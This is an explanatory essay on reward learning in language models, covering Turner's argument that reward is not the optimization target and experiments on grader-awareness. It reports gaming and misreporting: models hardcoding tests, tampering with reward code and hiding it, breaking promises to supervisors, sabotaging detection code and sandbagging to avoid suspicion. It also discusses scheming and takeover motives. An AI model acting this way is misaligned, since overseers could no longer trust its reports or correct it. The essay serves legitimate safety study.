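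Yue and colleagues call the pretrained starting point a double-edged sword. It leads the model to sensible responses, but responses that depart from it are mostly nonsense and score badly, so training tends to keep the model within familiar patterns. Programs that learned the board game Go from scratch could keep improving without this limit, because Go has far fewer possible moves than language has sentences.

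Developers can also hold a model near its starting point on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the standard form of group training includes a penalty for this, called the KL penalty. In effect, the algorithm maximises

average score − β × average of log(probability now / probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and the averages cover the responses that the model now gives. Take a starting model that gives response A 90 per cent of the time and response B 10 per cent, and a grader that gives B a score of 1 and A a score of 0. Without a penalty, training pushes B towards 100 per cent. With β at 1, the best balance has B at about 23 per cent, and with β at 0.1 it has B at over 99.9 per cent. If the starting model never gave B at all, B would stay at zero however weak the penalty was.

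An animal trainer has nothing like this formula, since she can't measure how far a pigeon has moved from its untrained behaviour and penalize it for the difference. The penalty doesn't necessarily preserve the range of problems a model can solve. A model that Yue and colleagues trained with a weak penalty did about as well on its first attempt as one trained without it, but solved far fewer problems within 128 attempts. Some developers leave the penalty out. Others keep it but update the reference model, as in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), where the researchers replaced it with a newer version of the model being trained whenever long training stalled or became unstable.

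### Reversion and instinctive drift

Further training can undo the effects of earlier training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, and found that even harmless examples weakened its refusals slightly. In 2024 Jiaming Ji and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models easily moved back towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

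This looks like the instinctive drift of the Brelands' pigs, which carried coins properly for weeks and then began to root at them. In both cases an older behaviour returned after training had suppressed it. But the pigs drifted while the Brelands were still rewarding them for carrying, whereas Qi's and Ji's models changed because someone trained them on something else. A finished model whose weights stay fixed cannot drift, although an unusual prompt may bring out a pretrained behaviour that later training did not suppress.

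The causes probably differ too. If the pigs rooted in response to a signal for food, then the reward helped to produce the rooting, and hunger made it worse. A language model's older habits don't grow stronger because a reward is near. They are also learned from the pretraining text, so developers can alter them by changing that text, while the Brelands could not change what pigs do with food.

Rewarded behaviour is not always easy to remove. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned to exploit loopholes in four artificial tasks, for example by claiming that wrong answers were correct. In several cases, these tricks were harder to remove when learned from reward than when learned by imitating another model.

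### When a reward teaches more than the rewarded act

A trainer who rewards particular acts may teach something broader. In 1969 Karen Pryor and colleagues described two porpoises in Hawaii whose trainers gave them food only for movements they had not rewarded before. The porpoises began to perform movements the trainers had never seen, so the animals had apparently learned to do something new rather than repeat a particular movement.

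Language models can generalise from a reward in more worrying ways. In reward hacking, also called specification gaming, a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend, such as by making a program report success before its tests have run. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when such tricks earn reward. They gave a pretrained model documents describing some hacks, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those hacks worked.

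The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways, which no one had rewarded. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had found similar effects, which they called emergent misalignment, after training models to imitate insecure code.

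One explanation is that in human writing, people who cheat often do other bad things too. An update that makes cheating more probable may therefore make the other traits of such characters more probable. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by changing the training prompt to say that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked nearly every time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The rewarded act was the same, so the difference must have come from what the prompt implied about it. This is strong evidence that a language model's repertoire affects what it learns from a reward, though the same test can't be run on a pigeon, which wouldn't understand an explanation of the rules.

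Models that learn to cheat do not always become more broadly misaligned. When the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study with open models, the models learned to hack, but only some became more broadly misaligned. In 2026 another team trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a more varied set of programming tasks without telling them about any hacks. Both learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and on one task it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on some tasks unlike those in training. But their misalignment scores were close to zero on six of Anthropic's tests for broader misalignment, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

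The team then tried to make GPT-OSS more misaligned by telling it partway through training that hacking was terrible. If disobeying such a warning taught the model that it was a bad model, its other behaviour should have got worse. It hacked less for a while and then returned to its old rate, but it became no more misaligned in other ways.

Both of the 2026 team's models became misaligned when the team trained them to imitate bad examples, so misalignment is possible in these models. The documents about hacking in Anthropic's study may have taught its model to see the hacks as part of a bad character. But Anthropic also found misalignment in models that had learned about the hacks only from a prompt, so the documents can't be the whole explanation. The 2026 team suspects that its models learned separate tricks instead of a general disposition, and says its training may have been too weak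 to instill one. Some researchers also report that earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment through reward failed and went unpublished, so the published cases may make this outcome look more common than it is.

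## Must a learner trained by reward pursue reward?

When GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its tests, it may have been pursuing a high score, or it may only have learned a trick that tends to work. The same question arose about rats that press a lever for food. Many researchers expected capable artificial agents to pursue the reward signal itself because they were trained with reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

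Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. One of his examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and each press updates its network. A reward optimizer would press the button itself and leave the rubbish on the floor. Turner makes three claims:

1. Reward is not, by definition, what a trained agent pursues.
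2. A reward function updates a network. It does not state a goal.
3. Agents trained by policy gradients will not mainly value the reward signal.

The third claim is a prediction, and it could turn out false even if the other two are true.

### The coin at the end of the level

Suppose an agent in a video game starts at the left of each level and gets a reward of 10 when it reaches a coin at the right end. An agent that always goes right would do well, and so would one that looks for the coin or one that does whatever it expects to bring reward. The table shows what each would earn in other kinds of level, assuming the agent understands the level, makes no mistakes and never touches a coin by accident.

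| Level | Goes right | Seeks the coin | Seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin in a side passage | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin at the right-hand end, plus a switch that gives 20 and ends the level | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If every training level is of the first kind, all three agents earn the same return, so reward alone can't determine which of them training produces. That depends on the network's inductive bias and on what it happens to try. If the developer moves the coin to a side passage in 2 per cent of levels, the agent that goes right earns an average of 9.8 while the other two still earn 10, so training favours those two. Training still doesn't distinguish seeking the coin from seeking reward, because no training level contains the switch.

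In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the game CoinRun on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made them much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the result, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere in the level.

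In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent, and the agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The agent sometimes got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues found other cases in which agents pursued something that had only accompanied reward during training. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Other agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When later given twice as many keys as chests, these agents usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

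These experiments show that an agent can earn high reward in training without learning to pursue what the designer was rewarding. They are weaker evidence about whether agents learn to pursue reward itself. An agent that wanted reward, but had only ever received it beside the right-hand wall, might believe that the wall produced it and so run past the coin too.

### The two claims about what reward is

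The coin example is enough to establish Turner's first claim. Sutton and Barto's textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward. This definition describes the purpose of the training procedure, but the procedure can produce a policy that earns high reward without pursuing it, just as Michie's matchboxes came to play well without pursuing anything.

People still confuse being trained by reward with pursuing it. Turner recalls that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was incredulous when Turner disputed a slide about agents that maximise reward. A reader suggested that Bengio was describing the training procedure and Turner the trained policy, but Turner thinks Bengio meant the policy.

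On the second claim, Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", whereas most practitioners treat it as a measure of how good each outcome is. The policy-gradient formula fits his description, since the return only scales an update. Designers also reward things they don't value in themselves. They may reward a robot for moving towards a bin because it would otherwise take too long to find one. Another example is the novelty reward that kept Singh and colleagues' agent searching for worms.

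A developer who gives a score of 1 to code that passes its tests wants working code, but a network trained on that score doesn't acquire the developer's goal just because the reward function expresses it. The claim fails for a program that uses the reward function itself to compare plans, because that program is trying to achieve what the function rewards. Turner allows for such programs by limiting the claim to "many setups".

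### Why Turner expected other goals

Turner's argument for the third claim starts with someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Reward would also strengthen a thought about how rewarding the pizza would be, if the person had one, but it doesn't automatically create such thoughts. Similarly, the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins when its reward arrives. By the time the robot understands the button, it already cares about putting rubbish away and has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would press it.

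This argument assumes that reward mainly strengthens what a network is already computing. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that language models start pretraining with no grasp of what words mean, yet acquire one during training. Turner replied that an agent in a maze has to distinguish exits from walls to choose its moves, so training will build that ability, but the agent doesn't have to compute anything about where a computer stores its reward. He corrected the essay in November 2022 because his original statement that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it is not true in general.

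Turner also assumes that thoughts about reward have no advantage over thoughts about anything else that accompanies it. He asks why we should expect a robot that works in a blue room to care about reward rather than blue walls. Christiano answers that the score often doesn't match how well the task was done, and whenever it doesn't, an agent that aims at the score earns more reward. Suppose that people rate a model's answers and slightly prefer confident ones, even when those answers are wrong. A model that considers what the rater will like can use this preference to score higher, but thinking about blue walls wouldn't raise its score. This objection is serious because few graders are perfect.

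Finally, Turner expects an agent to protect its existing goals. If the robot foresees that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of picking up rubbish, it will leave the button alone. People avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. Critics replied that an agent able to predict how training would change it could also predict the large reward, and would pursue it. But they assume that the agent chooses plans by their predicted reward, which is the point in dispute.

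A bigger problem is that the robot might press the button by accident before it understands what the button does. Turner would keep the button out of its reach until it does. Quintin Pope pointed out to him that even a robot that doesn't want reward might take control of the button to stop anyone from changing its goals.

### The human case

People are Turner's main example of learners who get reward but value other things. They care about their friends and their dogs, and few would give them up to have their reward circuits stimulated. He also mentions evolution, which selected for fitness without producing people who want fitness.

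However, few people have ever had the choice, and Olds and Milner's rats, which did have it, kept pressing the lever. Turner accepts that some people value reward strongly and that many value it a little. He guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. This guess doesn't settle the matter either, because the pleasure of eating may not be the signal that drives learning.

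Christiano also doubts that human goals come only from reward. He thinks that the fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed fit that theory badly, so something else in the brain may make people care about things other than reward. The human case therefore shows at most that a learner trained partly by reward can come to value other things. This supports the weaker claim that Steven Byrnes preferred, that such a learner won't necessarily try to maximise reward.

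### Planners that search for reward

Some programs do choose actions by looking for reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, searches through possible sequences of moves. When the search stops before the end of a game, a network estimates how good the position is. Suppose it estimates 0.7 for a move that captures a piece and 0.5 for one that sacrifices a piece. If a deeper search finds that the capture leads to a loss, worth 0, and the sacrifice to a win, worth 1, the program will choose the sacrifice.

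The writer Gwern Branwen argues that AlphaZero pursues reward. In his view, its network only stores shortcuts for the search, and enough searching would correct any errors in the network's estimates. When programs of this kind are ahead in Go, they will give up territory to make a win safer, because their reward depends on whether they win, not by how much.

Turner answers that the search usually stops long before the end of the game, so AlphaZero mostly pursues positions that its network rates highly. The network learned those ratings from past rewards, but they are not the reward itself. He agrees that a planner would pursue reward if it judged every plan directly by the reward it would bring. An example is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. He accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doesn't think real systems are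 becoming more like it.

Branwen's account of how AlphaZero chooses moves is the more convincing one, at least when AlphaZero can search far enough. But AlphaZero is like the coin agent in levels without a switch. Its model includes the board but not the computer that records the result, so it cannot consider a plan to get the reward without winning. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show whether it would prefer such a plan.

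In a note added to the essay in September 2023, Turner says that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, although he thinks its lesson applies more widely. These methods include the usual reward training of language models. But a language model has learned from text by people who plan, and it can write out a plan before it acts. A model-free update can therefore train a network that plans, and we can't tell from the update rule what goals the network plans for.

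### Guarantees and selection

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest return. The proofs require conditions such as trying every action in every state again and again. If the coin game had the switch, a learner that met these conditions would have to discover it and come to prefer it.

Turner replies that real agents don't explore like this. If the theorems applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world to take cocaine, provided it was rewarding enough. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Exploration can also fail because the policy almost never tries the switch.

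This answer is good for rare opportunities such as the switch, but less convincing for graders with small, common faults. Raters like confident answers, for example, and a model needs little exploration to be rewarded for them because it already gives some confident answers and some hesitant ones.

Another objection is that even if a single training run doesn't favour reward-seeking, researchers could favour it by comparing many methods and keeping those whose agents score well. Turner thinks this pressure is probably too weak to produce agents that care about reward. He also points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always goes with it. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, then selecting agents that get reward also selects agents that reach red objects. Researchers who choose methods by score can't separate agents that seek reward from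 agents that seek red objects if both score the same. Choosing by score could, however, add to the advantage that reward-seeking has when a grader is faulty.

### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which predicts a trained model's motives from the consequences of its actions. They consider "cognitive patterns", meaning anything inside the model that affects what it does, such as a habit or a goal. Their causal graph traces what happens when a pattern influences an action during training. In simplified form it is

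action → output that the grader likes → reward → stronger pattern → influence on the released model → long-term effects

A pattern is more likely to survive training if its actions lead to reward, because training then strengthens it. But the pattern can aim at any point in this chain of effects. A model may just have habits that the grader rewards, such as flattering the user and hardcoding the answers to tests. It may aim at reward itself, or at something close to it in the chain. Or it may be a schemer, which aims at something further along, such as long-term power, and earns reward as a means to it.

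If training worked perfectly, all of these models would behave identically until it ended. The graph therefore can't determine which motive will develop, so Mallen and Shlegeris have to rely on other considerations, such as which motive is simplest. Mallen has since stressed that the graph omits a model's reflection on its goals, which he thinks might be the main influence on them. Models might also pick up goals from each other after release, as people do through culture.

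### Fitness-seekers

In January 2026, Mallen's essay *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should also consider other motives close to it in the graph. Mallen uses "fitness" for a pattern's success in influencing the released model. A fitness-seeker might want a high score for the whole attempt, a high return for its current action, or influence on the released model.

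The first two are equivalent when a model gets one score for a whole response, because every token then has the same return. They can differ when separate steps earn separate rewards. Mallen thinks a model that cares only about its current action might be less dangerous, since a takeover would need many actions and the model might have no reason to continue it in later ones.

A pattern that earns more reward can also gain less influence, partly because of the safety limit on how much a single update can change a token's probability. As a simplification, suppose that this limit makes any return above 3 count as 3. A pattern that takes a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 has an average return of 10, but under the limit it counts for an average of only 0.03. Training therefore favours a pattern with a certain return of 2, which the limit leaves unchanged.

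To tell these motives apart, developers could honestly offer a model a very high score for doing something harmful, knowing they would withdraw any model that accepted.

| What drives the model | What it aims at | Likely response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| A collection of habits | Things that usually come before reward | Depends on the habits |
| Reward-seeking | A high score on this attempt | Accepts |
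| Influence-seeking | Influence on the released model | Refuses |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that influence would serve | Refuses |

The model has to believe the offer, but it may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it not to accept. Redwood Research also warns that training away every model that accepts could leave models that want influence but hide that they do.

Mallen gives one reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer has to work out that earning reward will serve its long-term goal. If that reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, reward doesn't help preserve it, so the reasoning may fade and leave only the desire to be selected. This is speculative, because nobody knows how quickly such reasoning disappears from a network.

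### Why varied tasks might favour reward-seeking

A coin-seeking agent would have nothing to pursue in a game without coins, but an agent that works out what the grader rewards could use the same approach in any game. If developers spread 1,000 training updates evenly over ten kinds of task, a habit that is useful for only one kind has about 100 chances to be reinforced, while a motive that is useful for all ten has 1,000. If they trained only on the kind of task where the habit is useful, both would have 1,000.

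A general motive to pursue reward prevails over task-specific habits only if what the model learns about graders in one task carries over to the others, and thinking about the grader works at least as well as the habits. Such thinking also has to develop early enough. If it is very rare at the start, the habits may already earn full reward before it becomes common, leaving the model nothing more to learn.

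Replying to this argument in 2022, Turner accepted that varied training could strengthen thoughts about reward, but said that it selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks. A wish to follow the user's instructions would also be useful in every task. Varied training is therefore a reason to expect general motives, but not reward-seeking in particular, unless graders often reward something other than following the instructions.

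### What Turner changed his mind about

In December 2025 Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent can't seek reward before it knows what reward is. This is plausible for a robot that starts with random weights, but language models are pretrained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning, so they may already think about reward when reward training begins. Turner said in the original essay that he hadn't analysed this case.

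The two-action policy shows how much difference this makes. Let *p* be the proportion of attempts in which a model thinks about its grader. With a step size of 1, the average change in the logit for doing so is

*p* × (1 − *p*) × (average return when it does − average return when it doesn't)

If the robot never thinks about its grader, *p* and the change are both 0. If a language model thinks about its grader in 1 per cent of attempts, and passes 60 per cent of those compared with 50 per cent of the rest, the change is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.001. The change is slow at first but speeds up as the thought becomes more common. If thinking about the grader doesn't raise the score, the average change is 0 however often the model does it.

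Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is what models know about reward. Another is that their training text may have taught them a stereotype of clever AIs as always trying to get reward, which they may act out. He also thinks that someone who wanted a language model to prioritise reward could easily make it do so, perhaps just by telling it to.

He stands by his first two claims, and nothing in the revision is evidence against them. He still predicts that ordinary training on reward won't turn a model into a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one. He doesn't consider a model that hardcodes the answers to its tests a counterexample, because it has found an unintended way to score well and may not be pursuing the score itself.

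## What do experiments show about whether language models pursue reward?

A model that hardcodes the answers to its tests may be pursuing a high score, trying to make the user think it has succeeded, or only repeating a trick it learned. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change something that training held constant, as psychologists did when they made a rat's food unappealing to it.

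Suppose a model that hardcodes test answers is told that its tests no longer affect its score, although the user will still see whether they pass. If hardcoding is a learned habit, the model would keep doing it. It might also keep doing it if its goal is to look successful, but it would have no reason to if its only goal is a high score.

Most experiments on specification gaming don't include a change like this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. On new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, its rate of cheating rose from 3 per cent before this training to 38 per cent after it. Versions of the model that had first been trained to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat. Reward can evidently overcome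 such training, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether the models pursue reward.

A model's own statements don't establish whether it pursues reward either. Turner points out that when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do this", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what people have written about AI, or explaining a step towards some other goal.

### An early test of reward tampering

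In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which tested whether a model that learns minor tricks will go on to change its own reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that were increasingly open to gaming. It could score well on an early task by agreeing with a user's political views, and on a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Finally, they gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward, which they had never trained it to do.

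The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In seven of those 45 trials, it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model that had not been trained on the series of tasks never changed its reward in 100,000 trials.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that neither training the model to stop gaming nor training it to be harmless eliminated the tampering. It also notes that the series of tasks was artificial and that ordinary training may never create such conditions. The experiment shows that tampering can develop from other kinds of gaming. The rarity of tampering fits Turner's prediction, but a model that pursued reward might also leave the code alone because it overlooked the opportunity or expected someone to notice.

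### What models write about their graders

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They examined o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had used reward to improve o3's abilities before giving it any safety training, and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way.

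In tests where the model could lie or cheat, the share of responses in which it wrote that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during the capabilities training, which had included no such tests. In tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked for metagaming, their term for a broader kind of reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test the model reasoned about oversight increasingly often while the length of its reasoning hardly changed.

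The released version of o3 had also had safety training. The table compares it with the late checkpoint on three tests.

| Test | Measure | Late checkpoint | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify a log or accept a penalty | Reasoning about oversight | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| | Misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Answer questions when a high score would block the model's release | Reasoning about oversight | 23.5% | 54.5% |
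| | Misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Admit that a programming task is impossible | Reasoning about oversight | 62.1% | 58.3% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the fall in the first test means the model acquired better reasons for honesty or just stopped writing about oversight. The second test shows that safety training didn't remove this reasoning everywhere. It is rare in ordinary use. In samples of traffic from OpenAI's products, the researchers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of internal conversations with the programming agent Codex and 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's replies.

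A model can reason about a grader without doing what it rewards. In another of these tests, o3 wrote about oversight more often as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether statements about oversight affect behaviour. They had little effect on open models' benchmark performance in one study, but made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in another.

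Developers report related evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarises several cases from Anthropic. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and, in about 5 per cent of the training episodes it sampled, found signs that the model was aware of a grader but didn't say so. Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

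Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 by altering the model's internal activity to suppress its representation of a grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. But the changes in behaviour were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post on OpenAI's blog, Højmark and colleagues describe such results as evidence that models are aware of graders, rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking.

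### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark's team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a more direct test in July 2026. If a model does what it believes its grader rewards, changing that belief should change its behaviour.

The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, all written as if the grader had a certain preference. They did this instead of describing the grader in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the description, or treat the exercise as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The documents described only what the grader rewarded, never how AI models responded, so a model could not simply copy behaviour it had read about.

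Even when an experiment succeeds in changing a model's belief about what the grader rewards, the result can be misleading. A model that adopted a style after learning that the grader rewards it may have done so because it inferred that users like the style too, rather than to get reward. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It read that European Union law required a style of programming, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

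To prevent this, the researchers set the grader against another authority that wanted the opposite. They then trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped, and compared the copies:

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other authority wants the opposite − rate of the same behaviour when their preferences are swapped

For example, a Python program works the same way whether its text is in single or double quotation marks. Suppose one copy of a model learns that the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double, while the other copy learns the reverse. The table shows what three imaginary models might do.

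| Model | Single quotes when the grader wants them | Single quotes when users want them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Has a habit of using single quotes | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A habit can't produce a gap, because both copies have it.

Differences in percentage points become hard to compare when a behaviour is already very common or very rare. For their main results, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting:

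log-odds = log(rate / (1 − rate))

A rise from 50 to 80 per cent takes the odds from 1 to 4, and a rise from 95 to 98.7 per cent takes them from 19 to about 76. Both multiply the odds by about four, so both give a gap of about 1.4, even though the first is a rise of 30 percentage points and the second a rise of less than 4.

The researchers tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, all from before its safety training. They used three choices of programming style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The four authorities form six pairs. The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint for every combination of pair and style choice, or 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 copies per checkpoint.

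Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour rose during training, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. This suggests that later checkpoints weren't simply better at absorbing documents, which should have made them more responsive to all the authorities. The rise was large for short Python problems, but smaller and less certain for a set of longer programming exercises and for tasks that included a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why.

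### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, a supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task, so it could not both keep its promise and finish the task.

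| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The copy of the late checkpoint that learned the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise about as often as the checkpoint had before reading any documents. Most of the gap between the two copies arose because the other became far more honest when it believed that honesty would score well. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often under both beliefs than it had before reading, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

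A second test gave the model a reason to falsify records for a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The choice was sometimes explicit in the late checkpoint's reasoning. In one response that the researchers picked out, the reasoning included both that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures and that graders usually check whether the tests pass. The plan that followed was to make the promise and break it, which the checkpoint did without telling the supervisor. A learned trick is a poor explanation for these results, because the same checkpoint behaved very differently when only its beliefs had changed.

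### Testing the measure on models with known aims

Nobody knew in advance whom o3 was trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. For instance, in one choice of style, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points.

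The method did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on average in the other three tests. The researchers attribute this more to the training than to the measure, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. Their explanation is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users, but the method has not passed every check.

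A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, where they learned to cheat by changing their test files. The researchers set the grader's preference between two ways of building a list in Python against the preference of each of the three other authorities, and measured how far each model followed the grader on average.

| Model | Grader gap before it learned to hack | Grader gap afterwards |
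|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Changing a test file has nothing to do with how a program builds a list, so a model that had learned only to change test files would not be expected to follow the grader's preference about lists. The gpt-oss-120b result therefore suggests that the model had learned something more general about pleasing graders. Kimi's smaller change matches Redwood's impression that this model had developed a weaker tendency to hack.

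### Limits of the July study

The training that implanted the beliefs may have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers did not compare the original and altered models across a wide range of unrelated tasks. Some of the documents were hard to believe, such as one in which OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotes a commitment. A model might follow the grader partly because the documents about the grader are more convincing. This could inflate the gap at any one checkpoint, but it would not easily explain why the gap grew during o3's training, since every checkpoint was trained on the same documents.

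Most of the results concern checkpoints that OpenAI never released, from one training run of one model, so they don't show how strongly the released o3 was drawn to a grader's preferences. OpenAI did release the original gpt-oss-120b, and its gap of 33 points suggests that safety training doesn't always remove the tendency. A small gap is hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents repeatedly before the method worked well, and on some tasks the models often failed to recall what they had read.

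Even a large gap doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model may value the score for its own sake, or it may want to protect another goal from retraining. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their measure can't distinguish them. It also can't rule out related motives that Redwood Research considers at least comparably plausible, such as wanting to influence the released model. The possibility that reward is only a means has experimental support. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) built a model that valued helping users. After training on reward, it followed an unhelpful company policy mainly when it was being observed.

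### Do the results refute Turner?

Turner has published the conditions under which he would accept that his prediction was wrong. Someone would have to show that a model trained by reinforcement learning does all of the following:

1. When it must choose between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it chooses reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks.
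2. It came to do this through standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward code or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to do the task isn't enough.

The July study comes closest to the second condition, because OpenAI had trained o3 to improve its abilities, not to pursue reward. The late checkpoint's 87 per cent is above Turner's threshold, but it doesn't satisfy the first condition, since finishing the task was also what the grader rewarded. The other copy is more relevant because it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though this usually meant giving up the task. However, a model that doesn't pursue reward might also keep a promise.

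In a simpler test, a user asked the late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4, which would earn the reward but wasn't what the user asked for. However, this is one response that the researchers selected, and the model didn't try to alter the grader. In some tests, the o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of their attempts, but reading a script doesn't change the score it gives.

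Denison's model acted on the reward signal, so it meets the third condition, but it did so in only 0.14 per cent of trials, after training designed to test whether small tricks would lead to this behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of the networks that grade chatbots, but its developers had trained it to do so, which the second condition excludes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked another company seemed to be trying mainly to understand their scorer rather than to steal answers, which is compatible with several motives.

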